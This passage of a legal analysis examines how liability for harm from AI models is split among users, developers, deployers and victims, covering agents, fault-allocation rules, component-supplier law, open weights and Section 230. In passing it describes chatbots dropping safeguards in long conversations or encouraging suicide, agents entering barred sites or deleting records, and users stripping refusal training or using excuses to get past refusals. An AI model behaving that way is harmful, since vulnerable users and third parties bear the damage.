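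Users are liable for what they do with a model just as they are for their other acts. A fraudster who sends a generated message has committed fraud, and Joshi's suit names Ikner as a defendant alongside OpenAI. In some settings, carelessness is enough to make a user liable. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed court papers citing nonexistent cases generated by ChatGPT. Police have arrested people for making abuse images with Grok, in some cases after reports from X.

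Deterrence works on users who can be found and have something to lose, but many deepfake users are anonymous. Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has instead banned apps and websites that let users create non-consensual sexualised images, with fines of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access or download. Providers violate the ban by letting users create the images, so nobody has to argue about whether the user's choice was a superseding cause.

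xAI sued to strike the law down, calling it an overbroad restriction on speech that could cover satire and pictures of shirtless men. It calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law at the end of July and again on 4 September. In the September ruling, he found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The free-speech challenge itself is still undecided.

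A fine on this scale gives a provider a strong reason to block anything resembling a nude, including lawful art and medical images. A design claim puts less pressure on providers, because a company with good safeguards can win even if a few users got past them. But the claim comes later, after the images have spread and the victim has found a lawyer.

### Agents that act on little instruction

An agent is a model-based system that takes actions itself, such as logging in to websites or placing orders. It may take dozens of steps after one short instruction. Often no human acts between the model's output and the harm, so the company cannot blame a later human choice. The dispute is then over who the agent's action should be attributed to.

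In 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a person, not the AI agent, accesses a computer. This matches the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. So no one can avoid liability by saying that the software acted alone. The ruling leaves open which person accessed the computer, and more than one person may have.

Suppose that a user asks a travel agent program for the cheapest flight, and the program logs in to an airline's site after the airline has told the program's maker to keep out. The user doesn't know about the ban. If the law treats the user as the one who accessed the site, both the user and the maker might escape liability. The user lacks the guilty knowledge that computer access laws usually require, and the maker, who has it, did not access the site. It would make more sense to base liability on who controlled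 the particular step. Here the maker did, because it could have blocked the airline's address. If the user had typed in someone else's password, the user would have controlled that step.

The ruling concerns access to computers, so courts hearing injury claims don't have to follow it. But they face the same choice when an agent sends a defamatory email or deletes a customer's files.

### From an innocent prompt to a determined bypass

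The table arranges the cases by how much the user contributed, assuming that the company's design was defective in each row but the last.

| What the user does | Example | Who answers for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Asks an honest question and relies on the answer | A patient follows a wrong medication schedule | Mainly the company; the user only if relying on it was careless |
| Shows signs of distress and then comes to harm | A teenager mentions suicide for months | The company, if the safeguard existed to prevent this harm and would have worked |
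| Gives a broad instruction to an agent | A travel program enters a site that has barred it | Whoever controlled the harmful step |
| Asks ordinary questions with a hidden criminal purpose | A gunman asks when a building is busy | The user; the company too if the whole record revealed the plan |
| Asks openly for something forbidden, and gets it | A user undresses a stranger's photograph | Both |
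| Offers a simple excuse after a refusal | "It's for a presentation" | Both, with more on the user |
| Works hard to defeat sound safeguards | A user strips the refusal training from a model | The user, in most cases alone |

Responsibility begins to shift to the user when they know their request is harmful, for example when they hide a criminal purpose. The company still shares responsibility at that point, because its safeguards exist partly to stop such users. It stops being responsible only when the user gets past reasonable safeguards, and it can become responsible again if it knows the user is dangerous. For example, a company that bans a dangerous user and then lets them return under a new account can no longer treat them as an unknown user.

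## Dividing the loss among developer, deployer, user and victim

When several parties contribute to one injury, the jury assigns each a percentage of the fault, and state law determines how much each pays or recovers. These laws differ so much that the same verdict can cost a developer three times as much in one state as in another, and leave the victim with nothing in a third state.

### One verdict under different rules

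Suppose a deployer builds a health chatbot on a developer's model. A user asks the chatbot for a diet plan and passes the plan to a friend, who follows it and damages his kidneys. The friend's loss is $1,000,000. A jury puts 10 per cent of the fault on the friend, who ignored a warning, 20 per cent on the user, 40 per cent on the deployer and 30 per cent on the developer.

Courts first deduct the victim's own share. Most states use comparative fault, which reduces the award by the victim's percentage of fault and leaves $900,000 here. Many of them also set a cut-off, under which a victim whose fault reaches 50 per cent (51 per cent in some states) gets nothing. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington DC still apply the older rule of contributory negligence to most negligence claims. Under that rule, any fault by the victim defeats the claim, so the friend would collect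 nothing.

The defendants owe the remaining $900,000. Under several liability the developer owes $300,000, the deployer $400,000 and the user $200,000. If the user and the deployer have no money, the victim gets only $300,000. Under joint and several liability the victim can collect the whole $900,000 from any one of them, so the developer pays it all if the others can't. The developer may then seek contribution, meaning repayment of whatever it paid above its own share, but that right is worth little against a bankrupt company.

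Some states compromise by imposing full liability only on a defendant whose fault reaches a threshold, often 51 per cent. At 30 per cent, the developer would pay only $300,000. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, instead spreads a share that can't be collected over the remaining parties, including a careless victim, in proportion to their fault. If the user and the deployer can't pay their $600,000, the developer (30 per cent) bears three quarters of it, bringing its total to $750,000, and the victim (10 per cent) bears the rest.

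| Rule | Developer pays if everyone can pay | Developer pays if the user and deployer can't | Victim then receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $300,000 after contribution | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Full liability from 51 per cent fault | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Reallocation of unpaid shares | $300,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
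| Contributory negligence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Thresholds favour companies that split the work. If one company had trained the model and also run the service, the jury would presumably have put about 70 per cent of the fault on it, and it would owe the full $900,000. Courts sometimes add shares together, as in a Pennsylvania case described in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, where a jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court combined the two shares into 64 per cent, which took the employer past the state's 60 per cent threshold. Courts would normally keep the shares of an independent developer and deployer separate, and the victim would bear the risk that one of the companies goes bust.

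How the loss is divided can also depend on the kind of loss. In California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are, defendants in negligence cases are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of losses such as grief and pain. When a teenager dies, most of the loss is grief and pain. But a California appeals court held in 1997 that companies in the same chain of supply remain jointly liable for everything if the claim is strict liability for one defective product. A family suing a small deployer and a rich developer therefore has much more to gain from a strict liability claim than from a negligence claim.

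Florida generally uses several liability, but its Supreme Court made an exception in 1997, in a case about a man shot in a store's car park. It held that a careless business could not reduce its share of liability by blaming a criminal whose act was a foreseeable result of its carelessness. If courts apply that rule to a chatbot in the suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI could not reduce its share by blaming the gunman, even though a jury would otherwise put most of the blame on him. OpenAI would still win if it persuaded the courts that the shooting was unforeseeable.

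### When the maker of a component answers for the finished product

A developer owes a share of the loss only if the law holds it liable, and a developer whose model is built into someone else's product can argue that the product was not its own. This problem arose with factory machinery long before software.

In 1996 McArthur Davis, a labourer, was unloading metal parts from a line of six Komatsu presses at a microwave oven factory in Memphis. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the machine when a hand breaks it. Another company, Orii, had drawn the layout to the factory owner's specifications. The layout put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. Davis reached in to remove a scrap of metal, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

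Davis settled with Orii and pursued Komatsu. A federal appeals court asked the Supreme Court of Tennessee what state law required. In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee court adopted section 5 of the 1998 *Restatement*. Under that section, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

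The trial judge had found nothing unreasonably dangerous about the presses when they left Komatsu, so Davis needed to show that Komatsu had helped to design the line. A Komatsu technician had installed the presses, but under the notes to section 5, technical services or advice alone do not count as substantial participation. A supplier does participate substantially if it designs a part to work specifically in that product, helps to change the product so that the part fits, or plays a large role in choosing the part. The rule spares other suppliers because a press maker that answered for every factory layout would have to employ experts to check layouts it had no part in drawing.

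California follows the same rule. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025), a standard jury instruction, requires the plaintiff to prove that one of the two situations applies. Its notes quote a court's remark that suppliers of versatile materials, such as chains, valves and sand, can't become experts in every product that might contain them. The court also considered whether the material was dangerous in itself, how much the buyer altered it, and whether the buyer could have discovered the hazard.

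Developers of general-purpose models can't foresee most of the products their customers will build, so they will like the comparison with sand. The comparison fails when the model has a flaw that every customer receives. If a model's safeguards weaken after an hour of conversation, they weaken in a tutor, a companion app and a teddy bear alike, and the plaintiff can argue that the component itself is defective.

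### Models sold through an interface, fine-tuned models and open weights

The FoloToy bear is a good test case for liability when a model is sold through an API. Suppose a child came to harm after a long conversation in which the model dropped its safeguards. The parents could sue OpenAI over the model itself without showing that OpenAI helped design the toy. OpenAI would reply that the model was reasonably safe for adults and became dangerous only when FoloToy put it in front of a small child. On that view, FoloToy's decision would resemble Orii's layout. Providing ordinary customer support to FoloToy would not defeat OpenAI's argument, because such support is a technical service.

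The parents would have another argument in California, where the component rule does not protect a supplier whose product causes injury when used as intended, without having become part of a different finished product. Some apps do little more than pass the user's messages to a model and display its answers under another name. The model in such an app has arguably not become part of a different product, so the developer may have to defend the model as its own product.

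OpenAI can also monitor customers and cut them off, which gives it control over a running model that Komatsu never had over a press. OpenAI exercises this control after the toy is designed, so it probably isn't participation in the design under section 5. It would matter more in negligence, where a plaintiff could argue that OpenAI should have acted sooner on what its monitoring revealed.

With a fine-tuned model, the main issue is whether the flaw existed before the fine-tuning. An expert could test this by running the same conversations through the original and adapted models. If both encourage suicide at the same rate, the developer supplied a defective component. If only the adapted model does so, the deployer created the defect, and the developer is liable only if it took part in the adaptation. Training a version to the customer's specifications would count as taking part, since it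 is much like designing a part for a particular product. Offering a tool that automatically adapts a model to examples the customer uploads looks more like providing a technical service.

Open weights are model files that anyone may download and run. EleutherAI released GPT-J in this form and had no part in Chai's app, so Pierre's widow could not have shown participation. She would have had to prove that GPT-J was defective as released and that the same defect remained after Chai's training. Section 5 also covers only those in the business of selling or distributing components, which may leave out a research group that gives its work away. A company that releases free weights to win customers for its paid services would find it harder to argue that Section 5 leaves it out.

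The harder claim against a developer that publishes open weights concerns safeguards that a downloader can remove. The developer can cite in its defense the New York case in which a buyer cut a hole in a machine's safety gate. The plaintiff can answer that anyone who publishes weights should expect people to remove the refusal training. But the plaintiff will find it difficult to name a safer version of the same open model, because anyone who has the file can change it. Often the complaint is that the developer should not have released the weights at all, which fits negligence better than a design defect claim.

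### Google and Character.AI

The claim against Google as a component manufacturer in *Garcia* survived the motion to dismiss. The complaint alleged that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google". If so, Google was in a similar position to a developer whose customer adapts its model. The complaint identified the model's human-like manner as the defect and alleged that it led Sewell Setzer to read too much into the model's words.

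The order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida is less convincing on participation. It relied heavily on Google's supply of the cloud services and chips that the app needed, but supplying something necessary is weak evidence of participation, since the app's electricity supplier did the same. The judge contrasted Google with a company that had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn and had escaped liability, although the seat maker seems to have done more design work than a company renting out computers. Google's spokesman also told WUFT (2025) that Google did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

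Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. She cited Google's own research into the dangers of LaMDA as evidence of knowledge, and its services to Character Technologies as evidence of help. In 2023 the US Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim against Twitter, partly because the terrorists in that case used the same service as everyone else. The judge treated Google's services differently because Google sold them only to sophisticated customers and tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. By that reasoning, a developer is fairly safe from this claim if it sells identical API access to thousands of firms, but at risk if it helps a favoured partner despite internal warnings.

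Google also mattered because it could pay damages. In August 2024 it agreed a $2.7 billion deal to license Character Technologies' model and bring the founders back to Google. Garcia alleged that this left behind "a shell of a company". If so, a verdict against Character Technologies alone might have been worth little under several liability. The founders were another possible source of payment. Garcia's lawyers announced in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction, but the judge had only denied the founders' motion for the time being, so that Garcia could gather evidence, and let them file it again in 90 days.

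No jury divided the fault in *Garcia* because the parties settled. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the January 2026 settlement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed *Garcia* and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The companies did not disclose the terms, so Google's share of the payment is unknown.

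### How contracts move the loss

A verdict sets what each company owes the victim, and contracts can then shift the cost between them. In the diet example, suppose the deployer had agreed to indemnify the developer against claims about the chatbot. The developer pays the victim $300,000 and recovers it from the deployer, whose total cost rises from $400,000 to $700,000.

A liability cap can also favour the developer. If joint and several liability applies and the user has no money, the deployer may have to pay the victim the whole $900,000. The deployer could ordinarily recover at least $300,000 of that from the developer in contribution. But if their contract limits every claim between them to $50,000, the deployer must bear the other $250,000 or more.

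Usage policies list what customers may not do with the model. They do not by themselves require any payment, but a breach entitles the developer to cut the customer off, may trigger the indemnity, and gives the developer evidence that the harm came from a use it never intended.

None of these terms binds the injured friend, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. He can collect from the developer regardless of what the deployer has promised. A user who clicked "accept" is in a weaker position, but under the 1998 *Restatement* a seller of new products cannot use disclaimers or waivers to defeat a valid product claim for bodily injury. Terms of service may still determine where the dispute is heard. In October 2024 a federal court in Maryland paused a man's suit against Microsoft over its Bing chatbot so that an arbitrator could hear it.

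If the deployer has agreed to indemnify the developer but cannot pay all its debts, the indemnity can reduce what the victim recovers, even though the victim never signed it. Suppose that several liability applies and the deployer owes the victim $400,000 but has only $350,000. Without an indemnity, the victim collects the full $350,000. With one, the developer also has a $300,000 claim against the deployer. If the two claims rank equally, the victim gets $200,000 and the developer gets $150,000.

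*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* leaves the split between developer and deployer largely to contract law, on the grounds that both are likely to be corporations able to negotiate. That assumption is reasonable for Microsoft and OpenAI, but a toymaker that accepts a developer's standard terms online has not negotiated the split.

### What jurors do with blame for the machine

All of these sums start from percentages that jurors choose, and some jurors would like to blame the AI itself, which cannot be a defendant or pay anyone. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, by Tin Trung Nguyen and four colleagues, reports an experiment on where that blame goes. The 199 participants, recruited in the United States through the research platform Prolific, were trained in the legal meaning of fault and each given two of four written cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned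 voice, a diet plan much like the one above, an unpublished novel that leaked through a chatbot, and an AI agent that deleted a shop's records. Each victim lost $100,000.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed an attention check in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some fault to the AI at least once. In the second phase, the researchers told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

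In the case of the leaked novel, one participant first gave the victim 10 per cent, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Moving the AI's share to the deployer would have given the deployer 55 per cent. Splitting it among the other three in proportion to their shares would have given the victim about 12 per cent, the deployer 47 and the user 41. The participant instead gave the victim 25 per cent, the deployer 30 and the user 45. Blaming the AI ended up costing the author $15,000 of his compensation and reduced the deployer's share.

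In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI (73 per cent), some of that blame went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Measured against proportional growth, the figure was 26 out of 95, or 27 per cent. The lower figure is safer because the higher one assumes that the deployer should take on all of the AI's share. About a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI came from the kidnapping and diet cases, where the researchers had told participants that nothing showed the deployer's system had caused the harm. A juror who gave the AI's share to the user in those cases may have been following the facts.

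In the third phase, participants learned a rule for dividing the loss and could watch a calculator turn their percentages into dollars. This tested whether people would adjust the fault shares to avoid a harsh rule, for example by cutting a victim's share from 50 per cent to 49. Few did. Among answers given under a rule with a cliff, a percentage at which the outcome changes sharply, 10 of 258 crossed it, against 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Together, the cliff rules raised the chance of a result favourable to the victim by 3.9 percentage points. Some of those who crossed gave new factual reasons. One raised the deployer's fault from 10 per cent to exactly 51 after assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, though nothing in the case supported this.

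The researchers conclude that lawmakers could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting jurors to invent fault. They cite as precedents Nevada and Oregon, which keep joint liability for some kinds of pollution, and the European Union, which applies it to companies liable for the same damage from a defective product. Joint liability would protect a victim when the user can't pay, but it wouldn't help a victim whose own percentage of fault has gone up, which was the only leakage in 23 of the 97 answers.

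The experiment is weak evidence about real trials. Every participant had a degree, worked alone from a short text, and heard no lawyers or witnesses. The cases treated the developer and the deployer as a single company, so the results can't show how jurors would divide fault between them. None of the cases involved a death. The kidnapping case involved a deliberate crime, but participants could not assign any fault to the scammer. Still, the diet case is a warning for families, because participants put an average of 64 per cent of the fault on the victim, enough to bar his claim in any state with a 50 per cent cut-off. California has no such cut-off, so a jury that blamed Adam Raine heavily would reduce his parents' award without eliminating it.

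### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado has legislated on the split that the experiment left out, but only for discrimination. Its 2024 AI law was challenged in federal court on constitutional grounds, and enforcement was then stayed because legislators were likely to replace the law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about people's jobs, homes, loans, insurance, health care, education or public benefits.

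Suppose an employer uses a developer's system to rank applicants, and the system marks down older ones. A rejected applicant sues under the state's existing discrimination law, since the act gives her no new right to sue. The court must divide liability between the developer and the employer according to their relative fault. The act does not create joint and several liability, so each pays its own share unless older law requires otherwise.

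The act also voids a contract between a developer and a deployer to the extent that it makes one pay for the other's own discriminatory acts. A developer with 30 per cent of the fault therefore cannot pass that share on to the employer, though it can insure against it. This rule does not protect a deployer that used the system in a way the developer did not intend, if the developer had supplied the documentation the act requires.

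In other respects the act favors developers. They are liable under it only when the deployer used the system in a way they intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. A company no longer counts as a "developer" if an unrelated firm modifies its system for a different use, which would protect most publishers of open weights. The maker of a component that ends up in a covered system without its actual knowledge is also exempt, which gives component makers a reason not to ask what their customers are building.

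A general chatbot falls outside the act if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids them. That policy could never bind the rejected applicant as a contract, but it helps decide whether the act covers her case. The exclusion fails if "a person" intended the tool for a hiring decision. If an employer pastes applications into such a chatbot, the applicant can argue that the employer is that person.

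## Section 230 and immunity for other people's content

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields some companies from liability, so a jury cannot assign them a share of the loss, however much they contributed to the harm. Congress wrote it to protect online services from liability for what their users post. OpenAI has pleaded it as a defense against the Raines, so a court may have to decide whether it also covers text generated by a company's own model.

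### What Section 230 protects

Section 230's operative provision, 47 U.S.C. § 230(c)(1), bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". To be protected, a company must show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, a term that covers nearly any website or app; that the plaintiff's claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information at issue; and that someone else provided that information. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so one post can have several providers, and a company that is one of them loses its protection for that post.

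Congress passed Section 230 in response to cases such as a 1995 New York decision against Prodigy, an early online service. Prodigy removed offensive messages from its boards, and the court held that this made it the publisher of the ones it missed. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen recounts the worry that such rulings gave services a reason not to moderate at all.

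Courts soon read the statute much more broadly than that history required. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the posts, received many abusive calls and death threats. He complained, but new posts kept appearing, and he sued America Online for being slow to remove them. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled against him. It held that Section 230 covers a service's decisions to publish, withdraw or alter other people's posts, even after the service learns that a post is false. The judges reasoned that a service liable after every complaint would delete whatever anyone complained about. In the European Union, by contrast, a host can lose its immunity if it knows of unlawful content and leaves it up.

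Other courts followed *Zeran* for two decades. Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, so it would not stop a federal prosecution over child abuse images.

### Helping to make content unlawful

A service can do a good deal to a user's post without becoming its co-author. The leading test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a Ninth Circuit case about a website that matched people looking for shared housing. The site made subscribers state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and used the answers to decide which listings to show. Housing groups alleged that this was unlawful discrimination. The court held that a site helps to develop unlawful content, and so loses its protection, if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The mandatory questions met that test. An open box for additional comments did not,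 because users chose for themselves what to write there. (The site won in the end. In 2012 the same court decided that housing discrimination law doesn't cover the choice of a roommate.)

The judges gave an example that fits language models well. An editor who corrects a user's spelling keeps the protection, but one who removes the word "not" from a message saying that a named person did not steal a painting is responsible for the resulting libel, even though the user wrote all the remaining words.

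Some claims avoid the question of authorship by attacking the design of the service. In 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at over 100 miles an hour. Shortly before, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. The parents of two of the men alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let their negligent design claim proceed past the pleading stage. Snap could have met its duty by changing the filter, without reading or removing anyone's messages.

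Under the test the Ninth Circuit restated in 2026, Section 230 bars a claim if the alleged duty would require the company to monitor other people's content. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), an underage boy who was assaulted by men he met on a dating app blamed the app's matching features. The court held that the features only helped users communicate, and his claims failed.

### The argument that generated text belongs to the company

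The case against immunity for chatbots has four premises.

1. Section 230 protects a company only against claims over information that someone else provided.
2. Anyone responsible for creating information, even in part, counts as a provider of it.
3. When a chatbot answers, the company's model composes the sentence. The user didn't write it, and neither did the authors of the training text.
4. Whatever makes the sentence unlawful, such as a false accusation, came from the model and not from the prompt.

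If all four are true, the company is a provider of the unlawful content and has no immunity. The first two follow from the words of the statute. The dispute is over who composes the sentence and where its illegality comes from. The source of the illegality varies from case to case. For example, if a user types a lie about a neighbour and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar, the lie came from the user.

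Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, told the Washington Post in 2023 that the statute "will not be a defense" when someone challenges content that ChatGPT created, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, agrees that providers are at least partial creators of what their chatbots write, because the output expresses the developers' own editorial framing. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar from the bench in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, but the Supreme Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230.

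The definition of a provider covers any "person or entity", and software is neither in the ordinary legal sense. This weakens the argument a company might make that the chatbot itself is the other provider. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who wrote an early article on libel by language models, also objects that immunity for AI libel would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

Miers's reason for denying immunity creates a problem for companies that also claim free-speech protection, because the more firmly a developer insists that its model's answers are its own expression, the harder it is to attribute them to someone else. Character Technologies avoided this problem in *Garcia* by relying on its users' right to receive speech, and it did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss.

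### The case for immunity

Miers herself once took the other side, arguing in a 2023 Techdirt article that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT because its output depends entirely on text from other people. A model learns which words tend to follow others from billions of sentences that its developer did not write. Search engines also select, shorten and rearrange other people's sentences, and courts have protected their results.

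The comparison with a search engine holds for a snippet, which anyone can trace to its source page, but not for a sentence that appears nowhere in the training data. A reporter also learns words from other people, but nobody would say those people provided the information in the reporter's story. A model that generates a new sentence is more like the editor who removes "not" than like a search engine, because rearranging innocent words can produce an accusation that none of their authors made.

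Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that a generative tool's output depends on the user's input, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. They therefore consider it as neutral as the tools that courts have long protected. This is the strongest argument for immunity, and it is persuasive when the user supplied the unlawful element. It is much weaker when the model added that element, because a company can offer the same service to everyone and still be partly responsible for creating the unlawful content.

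The last argument is that exposure to lawsuits would suppress lawful speech. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services that have to pay for long litigation will take down users' posts that nobody could have sued over successfully. Chatbot developers afraid of libel suits might likewise train their models to refuse all questions about living people.

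Suppression would be a real loss to readers, but a developer can test and retrain the one model that writes everything, a kind of control that a host lacks over what millions of strangers write. The fear of suppression is a better reason to require proof of fault than to grant immunity. Miers has moved towards a similar compromise. She expects that generative AI will eventually need its own kind of immunity, and finds it hard to justify liability when a company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got round them. Such a company would often win anyway under the ordinary rules on defects and superseding causes.

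### Two rulings on the same day

On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg ruled on Meta's motions in two class actions in San Francisco. Both concerned scams that used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to lure people into WhatsApp groups, where fraudsters urged them to buy Chinese penny stocks that then collapsed. Meta, which owns all three services, invoked Section 230 in both cases but won only one of the motions. Three weeks later Seeborg let Soelberg's estate proceed against OpenAI.

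The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had lost money, alleged that the scammers had used Meta's advertising tools, including Advantage+ Creative, which uses generative AI to alter images and write variations of an advertisement's text. They counted at least 86 variations of advertisements featuring Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist who was not involved in the scheme. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), which reprints much of the opinion, describes how a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about earning 10 per cent a week. The tool added a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system", which the journalist had not asked for. Judge Seeborg accepted that Meta's tools would not have written such lines without a scammer's prompt, but he held that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

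Judge Seeborg allowed claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding and abetting fraud. Meta argued that it had not known about the fraud because software reviewed its advertisements. He replied that Meta had chosen to use software, and that these advertisements were absurd on their face. 43(B)log's *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) objects that this reasoning treats general knowledge of scams as knowledge of a particular one, and penalises a company for automated review when human review on Meta's scale is unlikely. The objection matters for chatbot companies, whose moderation software also flags messages that no employee reads.

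In the Northern District of California's *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), the plaintiffs were financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used in advertisements. They argued that Meta had developed the false message by amplifying it with software that showed the advertisements to the people most likely to respond, but did not allege that Meta had helped make the advertisements. Judge Seeborg held that amplification only helped the scammers spread their own content, using neutral tools, and that Section 230 barred most of the claims. He dismissed the rest as badly pleaded but gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint.

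The two cases are close to a controlled comparison because they had the same judge, decision date, defendant and type of fraud. The plaintiffs and many of their legal claims differed, but Seeborg attributed the different outcomes to Meta's alleged part in creating the content. However, he was comparing allegations, not proven facts. Meta may have offered the *Suddeth* scammers the same tools, even though the victims' lawyers did not allege it.

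Before *Bouck*, another judge in the same district had refused to dismiss a similar suit in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), brought by a prominent businessman whom scammers had impersonated in cryptocurrency advertisements. That judge found a factual dispute over whether Meta's tools had shaped the advertisements in ways that could contribute to their illegality. Baran and her co-authors nevertheless call *Bouck* unprecedented, because Seeborg treated the generated text as Meta's own creation and not just as content it had helped with. A company that merely helped is usually liable only for aiding someone else's wrong, which requires knowledge, while a creator may be directly liable for false advertising without proof of intent. Baran and her co-authors also point out that *Bouck* does not bind other courts.

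Seeborg nevertheless dismissed *Bouck* on 11 June 2026 under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars most large state-law class actions over false statements that led people to buy securities. If Meta had helped to write the advertisements, the suit was about Meta's own false statements, and the Act applied. In July another judge in the district dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, Eric Goldman calls this a familiar trap, in which the argument that gets plaintiffs past Section 230 defeats the rest of their case.

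The securities statute is irrelevant to a death or a deepfake, but plaintiffs suing over chatbots face a similar dilemma. The easiest way around Section 230 is to argue that the company wrote the harmful words, but judges since *Winter* have been reluctant to apply product liability to words. A plaintiff who relies on a missing age check or an unused moderation flag avoids both problems.

### The social media trials of 2026

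Suits over social media addiction have tested design claims far more thoroughly than any chatbot case. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that social media platforms are not products, but that Section 230 did not bar a negligence claim over how the companies designed them. In the federal cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let plaintiffs sue over weak age checks and parental controls, but not over the lack of default time limits, which she regarded as part of publishing other people's posts.

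The first Los Angeles jury reached its verdict on 25 March 2026, the day after Seeborg's rulings. It found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta's share of the $3 million in damages was 70 per cent, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Meta then argued that Section 230 barred the verdict because the woman was addicted to other people's content, not the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

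A day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). In May, all four companies settled the first test case brought by a school district, Breathitt County in Kentucky, before trial and on undisclosed terms. The district had sought more than $60 million, and Fortune (2026) counted about 1,200 similar cases. The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reported that more than 3,300 suits were then pending in California's state courts and 2,400 in the federal court.

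Meta had meanwhile asked the Ninth Circuit to review Gonzalez Rogers's rulings before trial. On 10 August the appeal judges refused, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. A company that loses the argument early must therefore normally go through a trial before it can appeal, unless the trial judge gives permission to appeal sooner. This makes settling more attractive for a chatbot company with a doubtful Section 230 defence.

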